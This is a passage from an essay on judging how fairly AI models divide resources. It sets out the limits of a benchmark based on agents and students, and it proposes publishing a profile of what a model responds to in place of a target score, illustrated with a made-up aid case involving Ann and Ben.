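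This benchmark depends too much on the choice of model and language to be a neutral way to settle a disagreement between people. The agents' payoffs were also only symbolic, and their agreement is no substitute for the consent of people who would live with the result. The human groups are an imperfect benchmark too, since they consisted of Polish, Canadian and American students. Because chance assigned the incomes, neither version shows how the groups would judge income that people had earned or lost through their own choices.

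### Publishing a profile instead of a score

Researchers could also report what a model responds to without setting a target. In an invented profile for the case of Ann and Ben, Ann's share might rise by 30 points when she earned the money and fall by 20 when Ben can't buy food. Ben might get 8 points less if he lost his own money on a bet. The charity could compare these figures with its policy, and a different charity could judge the same model differently.

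A profile doesn't present one society's norms as correct, but creating one still involves moral choices, such as which facts to vary. A profile that omits whether Ben has children can't show that the model ignores that fact. A profile also can't show that a response is wrong without some standard to judge it by. Neuman points out that calling a model biased presupposes a view about what people are owed. The model's developer has to make such choices anyway, because training affects how the model responds whether or not anyone sets a target.

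A few requirements could accompany the profile without settling the larger dispute. For example, the model shouldn't give Ben less because of his name or because the prompt mentions him second. The charity would have to state which effects of work, need and blame it considers acceptable before it uses the model. The households should be able to see that statement and the profile, so they can challenge the policy as well as the model's decisions.
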